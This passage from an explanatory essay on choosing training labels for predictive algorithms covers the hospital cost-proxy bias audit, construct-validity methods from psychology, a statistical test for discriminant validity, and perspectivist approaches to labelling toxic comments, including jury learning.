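| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounts for about 40% more of the illness and about a quarter less of the spending, so the switch would make the label less useful to an insurer that only wants to find next year's most expensive patients. The researchers reply that these programmes don't lower costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. That is a good argument against total cost, but it doesn't settle the choice between the other two labels.

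It also leaves open whether the sickest patients are the right ones to select. A hospital would ideally know who will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. Someone with six well-managed conditions may gain less from a nurse's help than someone with two neglected ones.

Doctors make most of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected the score only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each score band.

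The researchers took their results to the tool's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. (A Chicago Booth summary gives 86%, which doesn't match the paper's counts.) This was a test on the manufacturer's data, and the researchers hoped that a later version of the product would include the improvement.

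### How to run a label-choice audit

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned this work into instructions for hospitals, insurers and regulators. They suggest that an organisation first list every algorithm it uses and put a senior person in charge of the list. The steps below cover a single algorithm, with some details added from the 2019 study.

1. Write down the decision that the score informs and what an ideal label would measure. Do this before opening the data. "Patients whose health a nurse could improve this year" is specific enough to argue about, and "high-risk patients" isn't.
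2. Find out exactly what the model predicts, and over what period. Its users may not know. In the playbook's example, the team leader answers that the tool predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's costs.
3. List the other recorded facts that could serve as the label. Beside each, note whom the records might miss and why.
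4. Choose the groups to compare, such as Black and white patients or rural and urban ones. Ask people who know the patients which groups might be losing out.
5. Check the score against its own label in each group. A gap here suggests an ordinary prediction problem, such as too few Black patients in the training data. If there is no gap, carry on, because the label may still be wrong.
6. Sort everyone into bands by score. For each band, plot each group's average on the best available measure of the ideal label. If one group's line is higher, its members have to be sicker to get the same score. Look hardest at the cut-off where decisions change, then repeat the plot with other measures.
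7. Retrain the model on each candidate label, keeping the inputs and the training cases the same. Give every version the same number of places, and record who gains a place, who loses one, and how much illness and cost the selected people account for.
8. Choose a label in the light of step 1, write down the reasons, and repeat step 6 with the new scores. If no candidate is good enough, collect better data or stop using the tool.

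The decision in step 1 also determines which mistakes matter most. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues contrast the care programme with triage in an emergency department. In the programme, giving a place to a fairly healthy patient denies it to a sicker one. In triage, a quick look at someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, while missing a heart attack may be fatal, so an auditor should concentrate on the critical cases that the score misses.

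Their claim that retrained algorithms "just work better, for everyone" can't be quite right where places are limited. If the Black share of the top 3% rises from 14.1% to 26.7%, some patients who would have had a nurse under the old label no longer get one. They are healthier on average than the people who replace them, which is a good reason for the change, but auditors should still count the patients who lose a place.

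### When several labels are defensible

An audit may end with two or three labels that all look reasonable. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measure how much the choice among them matters to individuals. They train a separate model for each label and blend the predictions:

score = w₁ × predicted cost + w₂ × predicted avoidable cost + w₃ × predicted illness

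The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The researchers argue that if each label is a sensible basis for the decision, so is any blend of them. For each patient, they compute the best and worst rank that any set of weights can produce. A patient who gets a place under some weights but not others is "flippable", and one who always or never gets a place is "stable". The task's ambiguity is the share of flippable patients.

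Suppose a programme has two places and four candidates, and uses only two labels.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Cora | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Ana always gets a place and Dev never does, whatever the weights. The other place goes to Ben if cost has more than half the weight and to Cora if it has less. Ben and Cora are therefore flippable, and since they are two of the four patients, the ambiguity is 50%.

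The researchers applied this to a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential records. Across the three labels, the ambiguity was nearly 5%, which is large for a programme that automatically selects only about 3% of patients. When the researchers kept the label fixed and varied the model, allowing any model that predicted the label almost as well as the best one, the ambiguity was slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. Selection was more consistent in a hypothetical larger programme with room for the top 10%, where more than half of the selected patients were stable.

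Stability across labels is a good answer to a patient who asks why someone else got the place, but it depends on which labels are on the list. If all the labels come from insurance claims, a person who never sees a doctor will be rejected under every one, however ill they are.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. Those weights were 95% on illness, 5% on total cost and zero on avoidable cost, and the blend still captured each of the three outcomes reasonably well. An auditor should use this kind of search with care, because a larger share of Black patients doesn't by itself show that a label is closer to need. The plot in step 6 is better evidence. Someone who adjusts the weights until the racial mix looks right is no longer measuring illness, though they may have another good reason to do it, such as making up for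 past neglect.

### What auditors have done since

At first, eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. By 2021, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues had thanked several partners by name, including Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and Harvard Pilgrim Health Care. They also reported working with several regulators, accreditors and quality agencies, and advised investigators to start by demanding a company's list of algorithms, since a regulator can't examine a tool that nobody has disclosed.

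One of their partners, a large academic medical centre, was worried about the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every American emergency department uses for triage. The index depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. Doctors and nurses drew up a list of conditions they wouldn't want to miss, and the team found that the index was much better at catching them in white patients than in Black patients.

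Other developers have caught a bad label before using it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon. The model predicted longer stays for people from poorer areas, which would have steered help away from them, and the developers abandoned it. Published guidance, such as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, also includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy. The checklist's developers piloted it on models of hospital readmission.

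More recent audits look for errors within racial groups. A score may be too low for Black patients on average because they are concentrated among the kinds of patient for whom it is too low regardless of race, or because it treats similar Black and white patients differently. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, separated these explanations by sorting patients into "pockets" with similar predictors of illness. They used the same synthetic data and converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no error overall, but the score predicted too little illness in a pocket of very sick patients, which held a third of the yearly records, and too much elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that pocket, and a racial gap also remained within it, so both explanations were partly right.

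### The second measure is also a proxy

An auditor who wants to show that cost is a poor measure of illness needs another measure of illness, which will also be a proxy. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, which people get only if they see a doctor. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues concede this and list insurance codes for disease among the labels with a high risk of bias. This limitation is easy to forget once an audit has succeeded. For example, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* describes the 2019 data as containing the "true label" of health care need.

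UK Biobank, a large research project, took blood from all its participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of the people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment for it on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Some of these people had borderline results that a doctor may have sensibly left alone.

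The researchers then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results. For diabetes, the entire shortfall was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, compared with 89% for the model trained on blood results. That model reached 89% by flagging 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants, of whom only about 3% had a result in the diabetes range.

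The anaemia results are a bigger problem for auditors. Jeong and colleagues compared models trained on four kinds of label, and the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia in the enrolment blood tests. An auditor who used later diagnoses as the second measure would have picked the label that gave the worst anaemia detection.

Defenders of the audit can reply, fairly convincingly, that the second measure in the 2019 study need not be perfect if its errors understate the gap between Black and white patients. Suppose doctors record 80% of Black patients' chronic conditions and 90% of white patients'. The recorded averages of 4.8 and 3.8 conditions at the cut-off would then correspond to true averages of about 6.0 and 4.2, a wider gap than the one measured. The gap would vanish only if doctors recorded white patients' conditions about 79% as completely as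 Black patients', which seems unlikely given the barriers to care that Black patients face.

An auditor should do this calculation each time, though, because the errors aren't always in the expected direction. In the British data, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white people and in people from the most deprived areas, and differences in severity didn't explain this.

Another reply is to use several measures with different faults, as the 2019 researchers did with blood pressure, cholesterol and other tests. Jeong and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that HbA1c, the standard test for diabetes, gives higher readings in Black and South Asian people than in white people with the same blood sugar. That may account for part of the diabetes gap in both studies, but it can't explain the gap in blood pressure. But all the hospital's measurements exist only for patients who turned up.

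The best remedy for that is to measure the people who are missing. One partner of Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues wanted to find diabetics with poorly controlled blood sugar. It trained a model only on patients who had taken an HbA1c test, used it to score those who hadn't, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. In early results, the highest scorers were disproportionately patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods. Measuring only some people can also help. In the British study, adding the cases found by blood test to the recorded diagnoses recovered part of the loss.

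This works for anaemia because doctors broadly agree on what it is and a laboratory can test for it. Contested categories may have no such test. An auditor could compare a police list of gang members with one from youth workers. But if the police count anyone who spends time with members and the youth workers count only those who take part in crimes, no third list will show which is right.

Even then, the audit can show how many people's treatment depends on the definition, and who they are, which is well worth knowing before anyone acts on the list. But this falls short of the view's claim that an audit can find the right label. Step 1 requires a description of the ideal label, and the counsellor and the head of mathematics would write different ones.

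## The view that a label is a measurement and must be validated

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to test for traits such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. They could compare a new anxiety test with a psychiatrist's opinion, but the opinion was not necessarily better than the test. Some researchers now argue that a training label is also a measurement of a construct, and that anyone who uses it should first gather evidence of its construct validity, or how well it captures what it is said to capture.

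A hypothetical hotel chain wants a model to pick good receptionists from their applications. Supervisors have rated past receptionists from 1 to 5, and the chain labels everyone with a 4 or a 5 a "good employee". This is a sensible first choice, since supervisors see the staff at work, but a supervisor may also give someone a 5 for being cheerful or for never asking for a weekend off.

### The network of expected relations

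Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test when no single outcome fully defines the quality it is meant to measure. Their example was an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since an ambitious student would sweat too.

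The researcher therefore looks for more evidence. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X is almost uncorrelated with social class, career aims or values, which is evidence against the view that it measures ambition. No single result defines anxiety, but together they make anxiety a better interpretation of X than ambition.

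Cronbach and Meehl call the set of claims behind such an argument a nomological network. Some claims link the construct to observable things, and others link it to other constructs. For the hotel chain, the network might include the claims that good receptionists get fewer complaints, that new staff learn faster beside them, and that being good is unrelated to coming from the supervisor's home town. Each claim implies a correlation that the chain can check.

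If the chain finds that highly rated receptionists draw as many complaints as the others, the rating may not measure good work. The theory may also be wrong, perhaps because managers send the angriest guests to the best receptionists. Or the study may be faulty, because many guests complain to head office and the hotel doesn't record those complaints. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to change the theory after a failure, but only if she tests the new version on fresh data, since otherwise an analyst could defend any label by changing the theory to fit the results.

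They also warn against treating an expert's judgement as the standard. In one example, a psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as "rigid", partly because the man straightened a desk blotter. A supervisor's rating of 5 may similarly rest on one memorable evening. A measure can even become more trusted than the judgement first used to check it. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because it tended to agree with teachers, but by 1955 they would trust a high score over three teachers who called the child stupid.

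Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge. Squaring this gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% reflects it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the share that reflects creativity. This lower limit is too high if the test and the task share some other influence.

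### Separating the trait from the rater

A supervisor who likes a receptionist may rate her highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which he thought unreasonably high. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed detecting such effects by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

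One of their examples, from a 1956 study of 166 people, resembles the hotel's case. Peers rated each person's intelligence and effort, and the researcher also had an objective measure of each.

| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Measured intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated effort | 0.66 | | |
| Measured intelligence | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| Measured effort | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a table:

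1. Two measures of the same trait should agree reasonably well. Here the correlations are 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, which looks promising. This is evidence of convergent validity.
2. They should agree better than measures of different traits made by different methods. They don't, because rated intelligence matches measured effort (0.46) as well as it matches measured intelligence.
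3. They should also agree better than measures of different traits made by the same method. The ratings fail badly, since rated intelligence and rated effort have a correlation of 0.66.
4. When there are more traits, the same ones should go together whichever method the researcher uses.

The last three concern discriminant validity, the part of construct validity that covers whether a measure avoids capturing something else. In this study, peers seem to have given clever people credit for effort, or hard workers credit for intelligence, although the objective measures of intelligence and effort were almost unrelated.

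Most of the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected were no better. When naval officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, only one of 11 aspects passed the second check. The best results came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Staff also rated the trainees, after seeing the other ratings. Of 22 traits, 13 stood out clearly from the rest in all three comparisons. People who know each other well can apparently tell some traits apart, but even for the four best traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46.

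The hotel chain could ask both supervisors and guests to rate employees' friendliness and efficiency. If supervisors' friendliness ratings correlate more strongly with their own efficiency ratings than with guests' friendliness ratings, the "good employee" label probably depends a good deal on how much supervisors like the employee in general. A label that passes this check could still be measuring some other unintended trait because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, a researcher can show that a measure differs from particular traits but never from all others.

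### Seven kinds of validity for one label

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning. They start with reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed. If a receptionist works in much the same way for two years but gets a 2 the first year and a 5 the next, that suggests the rating is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach then list seven kinds of validity, which apply to the hotel's label as follows.

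- Face validity means that the results look plausible. The chain could read through the names of people with a 5 and see whether their colleagues are surprised. This is subjective, so it is only a start.
- Content validity means that the label covers the whole construct and nothing else. The chain first has to say what it means by "good employee". It must then check that supervisors see the relevant work, which a day manager may not do for a night receptionist. The scale must also combine the parts sensibly, and a single number lets charm make up for carelessness with money.
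- Convergent validity means that the rating agrees with other measures that researchers have already validated, such as scores from trained inspectors who pose as guests. A second supervisor's rating is weaker evidence, because the two may share the same prejudices.
- Discriminant validity means that the rating follows other traits only as far as they are really related to good work. Some correlation with fluency in the guests' languages is reasonable. A strong correlation with age would be suspicious.
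- Predictive validity means that the rating predicts relevant facts that played no part in it, such as repeat bookings. The usual test on held-back cases doesn't check this.
- Hypothesis validity means that the ratings support interesting theories about the construct, for instance that good receptionists make junior staff less likely to quit. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between this and predictive validity is blurred.
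- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the rating. If receptionists learn that it decides promotions, they may stop reporting faults that embarrass their supervisor.

Researchers disagree about whether consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measurement, belongs with the other kinds of validity. Those who would exclude it argue that a thermometer can be accurate even if someone misuses the reading. Jacobs and Wallach include it because social measurements change how people behave and how they understand the construct being measured.

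Their closest real example is the scores that many American school districts calculate for teachers from changes in pupils' test results. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. The first case is better evidence against the scores, because a teacher's skill is very unlikely to change that much in a year. The second teacher's reviews are also ratings, so the conflict alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

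Schools also responded to the scores by teaching to the test. One widely used system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think these lower scores are far more likely to reflect social inequality than a tendency of better teachers to avoid such schools.

### How past decisions shape the label

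These checks were designed for tests that a psychologist gives to everyone in a study, but the hotel has ratings only for people it hired, and its own decisions may have affected those ratings. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to keep track of both problems. The diagram has five main parts: the facts available to the model (X), facts that only the human decision-maker sees (Z), the decision (D), the construct (Y\*) and the proxy label (Y). Arrows show which parts can influence which others.

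In the hotel's case, X is the application form, Z includes how the applicant came across at interview, D is the decision to hire, Y\* is being a good employee and Y is the supervisor's rating. The diagram shows five ways for the label to mislead:

- Measurement error: the rating differs systematically from the quality of the person's work.
- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome, as when extra training earns a weak recruit a 4.
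- Selective labels: rejected applicants have no rating.
- Selection bias: past managers favoured some applicants, perhaps those with degrees, so the data contain few people without one.
- Confounding: something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome. A confident manner may win someone the job and later a high rating.

When the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when a model estimates the calories in a photographed meal, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. Hiring can involve all five, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

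Guerdan and colleagues also split the modelling into two steps. A measurement model estimates the construct from the records, and a prediction model predicts that estimate from the facts available when someone applies. The chain's measurement model is the rule "good if the rating is 4 or 5". Tests on held-back cases check only the prediction model, so to validate the measurement model, developers need the kinds of evidence that psychologists use.

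Developers can examine a label with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which they imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and list what would still worry them. If the chain would still worry about supervisors' favourites, a more accurate model won't help. Researchers often skip this kind of check. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI predictions and found that 66 treated the label as identical to what it was meant to measure. Only one examined measurement error.

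### A statistical test for the wrong target

Jacobs and Wallach give no rule for how much correlation with race or age is too much. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test that compares how well a score predicts a suitable outcome and an unsuitable one.

1. Choose the outcomes, all of them yes-or-no. A permissible outcome is a reasonable proxy for the construct, such as a good rating. An impermissible outcome is something the score should not be predicting, such as gender or, for a test of depression, chronic pain.
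2. Calibrate the score separately for each outcome. Using cases set aside for this purpose, the analyst fits a curve that turns the score f into a probability: Pr(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B)). The values of A and B differ for each outcome. A score built to predict ratings therefore also yields a probability that the applicant is a man.
3. On a further set of cases, calculate the loss for each outcome, which is a penalty for the gap between the probability and the truth. Suppose the calibrated score gives someone an 80% chance of a good rating and a 60% chance of being a man. She is a woman with a good rating. Using squared error, the losses are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for the rating and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for gender.
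4. Subtract the permissible loss from the impermissible one. Her difference is 0.32, and because it is positive, the score predicted her rating better than her gender. If there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks each person's losses and records where the impermissible one comes.
5. Start from the hypothesis that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one. Reject it only if the observed differences would be very unlikely if it were true, usually with a limit of 5%. Rejecting it establishes discriminant validity with respect to that one outcome.

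If the analyst can't reject the hypothesis, the result is inconclusive. The procedure limits the chance of passing a bad score to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of failing a good one, which can easily happen with a small sample. Coston advises collecting more data first. If the score still doesn't pass, developers should reconsider the label and the task, because the 5% limit no longer holds if they keep adjusting the model until it passes.

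Coston tried the test on records of American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The table shows how closely its score followed each outcome. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

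| Outcome | Correlation with the score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Overall grades | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The score was built to predict grades but tracked race more closely. The test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

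The table is probably better evidence about race than the test is. In these data 93% of students were white, which makes race easy to predict even with a useless score. If every student had the same score, calibration would turn it into a 93% chance of being white. Its average loss would be about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale that Coston used, compared with 0.69 if the same score were used to predict whether grades were above or below the median. That difference of 0.44 is most of the 0.50 difference that Coston found between race and grades. Calibration doesn't make a common trait as hard to predict as an evenly split one, although it is meant to remove the effect of such uneven groups.

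Two of Coston's other results suggest the same problem. The score barely predicted whether a student came from the highest income group, with an AUC of 0.54, but it still did not pass for income because only about 8% of students were in that group. Coston also trained a model to hide race, which cut the correlation with race to 0.10, below its correlations with grades and bar passage, but this model did not pass for race either. An analyst could reduce the problem by measuring how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome. There is still good reason to worry about the law-school score, because the AUC of 0.89 isn't affected by the share of white students.

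Coston also tested COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, on data from Broward County in Florida. The permissible outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed for age and narrowly failed for race, where the p-value was 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, lowered from 0.05 because there were two tests. Coston reports the same race comparison as a pass in an appendix. The race result is too close to the threshold to carry much weight.

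Even if COMPAS had clearly passed the test, the result would have shown only that it predicts arrests better than it predicts race, not that arrests are a good measure of crime, which is a question of convergent validity. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, a problem with other arrest labels too.

### Measuring social concepts in text

The hotel's supervisors may also write comments, and the chain could use software to score the comments for "leadership". Such software usually turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Researchers then use the distance between two embeddings as a measure of something social, such as novelty or bias. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that this often just gives the distance a new name.

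Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose a text depends on the construct, c, and on an irrelevant factor, z, such as style. A model that stores c and z separately and one that stores mixtures of them, such as 0.6c + 0.8z, may account for the texts equally well. Without labels or other outside information, developers can't tell which model they have. The proof covers an idealised case, so it doesn't show that any particular system mixes the two, but developers shouldn't assume that theirs keeps them separate.

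Distances can mislead even if c and z are separate, because the squared distance between two texts is the sum of their squared differences in c and z. If two scientific papers differ by 1 in their ideas and by 3 in their vocabulary, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, and vocabulary accounts for nine-tenths of the supposed novelty.

Li and colleagues propose a three-phase protocol. In the first phase, researchers define the construct, list the irrelevant features that might affect the score, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. In the second, they design the score to reduce the effect of those features. They might mask names, standardise the style, or have a language model rewrite each text without the construct and subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. For the hotel, this last method would mean rewriting a supervisor's comment to remove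 any sign of leadership while keeping its length and tone.

In the third phase, the researchers publish the evidence on "validity cards". One card covers stability when they change small details of the method. Another covers whether irrelevant features can explain the score, and whether the score still adds information after accounting for those features. The others cover agreement with an independent measure, the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring examples, and the prediction of later outcomes.

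The researchers tried two of the cards on a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But features based on word frequencies, which were meant to capture the topic, explained 78% of the variation in the score. This may not be a flaw, because the word "thanks" is itself a good sign of gratitude. To use this card properly, researchers have to decide which words belong to the construct. The score did rate a sarcastic "thank you" as grateful, which is a mistake one would expect from counting words.

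Li and colleagues disagree with researchers who think a high correlation with human labels is enough to validate a measure, because people and models can make the same mistake, as when both treat African American English as toxic. They also examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability, but only one did so for convergent validity and none for discriminant validity. These counts depend on Li and colleagues' judgements of what the papers reported.

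Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the test. Until that person has evidence, they would use a score to choose whom to look at more closely, but not to decide anyone's case. A hotel that followed this rule could use its hiring model to choose which applicants to interview first, but not to reject applicants automatically.

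### When people disagree about the construct

Cronbach and Meehl themselves raised the main objection to this approach, which is that it seems to require agreement on what the construct is. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. They concluded that public validation is impossible unless people accept largely the same network of claims.

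The hotel chain could easily run into this. Suppose its sales director thinks a good receptionist sells room upgrades, while the front-desk manager thinks a good one helps colleagues. The ratings correlate at 0.5 with upgrades sold and −0.1 with colleagues' reports of being helped. Both accept the figures, but the director thinks they support the label and the front-desk manager thinks they discredit it.

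Jacobs and Wallach reply that developers can validate a label for a contested construct as long as they say which meaning they are measuring. At the hotel, the exercise settled nothing but was still useful. Before it, both managers could assume that "good employee" meant what they had in mind. Now they know that the model will favour people who sell upgrades, and they can argue about whether to hire on that basis. They could also split the label in two, as the school could with "at risk". Campbell and Fiske thought researchers should consider this possibility whenever two measures of a supposed trait disagree.

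This is a good reply, but it depends on someone collecting evidence that each side considers relevant. If the sales director runs the study, it may not cover whether the receptionists help their colleagues, and the label will look well supported. The front-desk manager would then find it harder to object to the label than if there had been no study.

People who disagree about what a construct is may still agree about some things it is not. Neither manager would accept a rating that mostly reflected friendship with the supervisor, so both could accept a test that ruled this out. Discriminant validity may therefore be more useful than convergent validity when a category is contested. But people can also disagree about what a construct is not. To run Coston's test on a police list of gang members, an analyst would have to decide whether having a brother in the gang is an impermissible outcome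 or part of what membership means, and the police and the youth workers may disagree.

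## The view that disagreement over the category belongs in the label

Developers usually pay a few raters to label each comment, keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. For contested labels such as "toxic", "hateful" and "harmful", researchers known as perspectivists recommend keeping every answer, along with some information about the person who gave it. They argue that many comments have no single correct label, because people with different experiences can read the same words differently without anyone making a mistake. Gallie similarly thought people could argue endlessly and reasonably about art.

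### Five raters and four comments

Suppose a local newspaper wants to hide toxic comments on its website, and five raters label four of the site's comments. Ruth, Sol and Tess grew up in the town, while Uma and Vik moved there from abroad.

| Comment | Ruth | Sol | Tess | Uma | Vik | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deport the lot of them" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
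| A cheerful remark about the parade, with two swear words | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0.6 |
| "Funny how the thefts began when the new families came" | no | no | no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| "The mayor is a clown" | yes | no | no | no | no | 0.2 |

By majority vote, the first two comments are positive examples. A model trained on these labels learns that the parade comment is as toxic as the call for deportation, and that the remark about thefts is as harmless as the joke about the mayor.

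The newspaper could instead use the last column as a soft label. A common way to train on soft labels is to minimise

loss = −[p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

where p is the share of raters who said yes and q is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when q equals p. For the parade comment, a prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67 and a prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85, so the training discourages false certainty. The newspaper still has to choose a cutoff. It would hide three comments at 0.4 but only one at 0.8.

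A third option is to choose a jury. The editor might give people from abroad two of the three seats, since many of the nastier comments are about them. If the jurors are Tess, Uma and Vik, a majority would hide the first and third comments. The parade comment stays up and the remark about thefts comes down, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

### Dialect and raters' attitudes

Some of the evidence that raters' backgrounds matter comes from research on dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used hate-speech datasets. Models they trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified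 as African American. The researchers attributed this to raters' insensitivity to dialect, and proposed drawing raters' attention to a tweet's dialect or its writer's likely race.

This supports the perspectivists only in part. A rater who mistakes a friendly greeting for an insult because she doesn't know the dialect is missing a fact that someone can tell her, so there is little reason to preserve her answer as a perspective.

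In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) also looked at raters' beliefs. They asked 641 Americans to rate five anti-Black posts, five posts in African American English and five containing swearing, and surveyed them on seven attitudes, including views on race, tradition and free speech. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech was harmful tended to rate them as more racist (0.53).

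For the posts in dialect, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09. Squaring these figures suggests that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation for the dialect posts. Politics seemed to matter more in a second study, in which 173 people rated a more varied set of 571 posts, some with slurs. Conservative raters found the dialect posts both more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

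Black and white raters gave similar offensiveness ratings. They did not differ significantly on the dialect posts and differed only slightly on the anti-Black ones, which Black raters scored 3.85 out of 5 on average and white raters 3.59. A dataset that records raters' race but not their attitudes would therefore miss much of what explains their answers.

The researchers also tested Perspective API, a popular commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it would be a damaging result if confirmed. Both correlations are weak, so the detector's scores didn't match either group's ratings well.

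### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets a website's operators choose whose judgements its classifier follows. Their dataset had 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed 36% of the time. The paper cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the analysts properly accounted for people outside the majority.

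The system works as follows.

1. The site decides the make-up of a jury, usually of 12. It might ask for six women and six men, with three Black jurors.
2. The system fills the seats at random with raters from the dataset who fit the description.
3. A model predicts how each juror would rate a new comment. Like a film recommendation system, it combines the content with the person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.
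4. The system averages the jurors' predicted ratings. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up, 100 in the main test, and uses the median result.

No juror reads the comment, so the system depends on how well the model predicts their ratings. The model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given raters' groups but no information about them as individuals had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the overall improvement. An error of 0.61 is still large when the line between toxic and not toxic is at 1, but averaging over ten people reduced it to 0.27.

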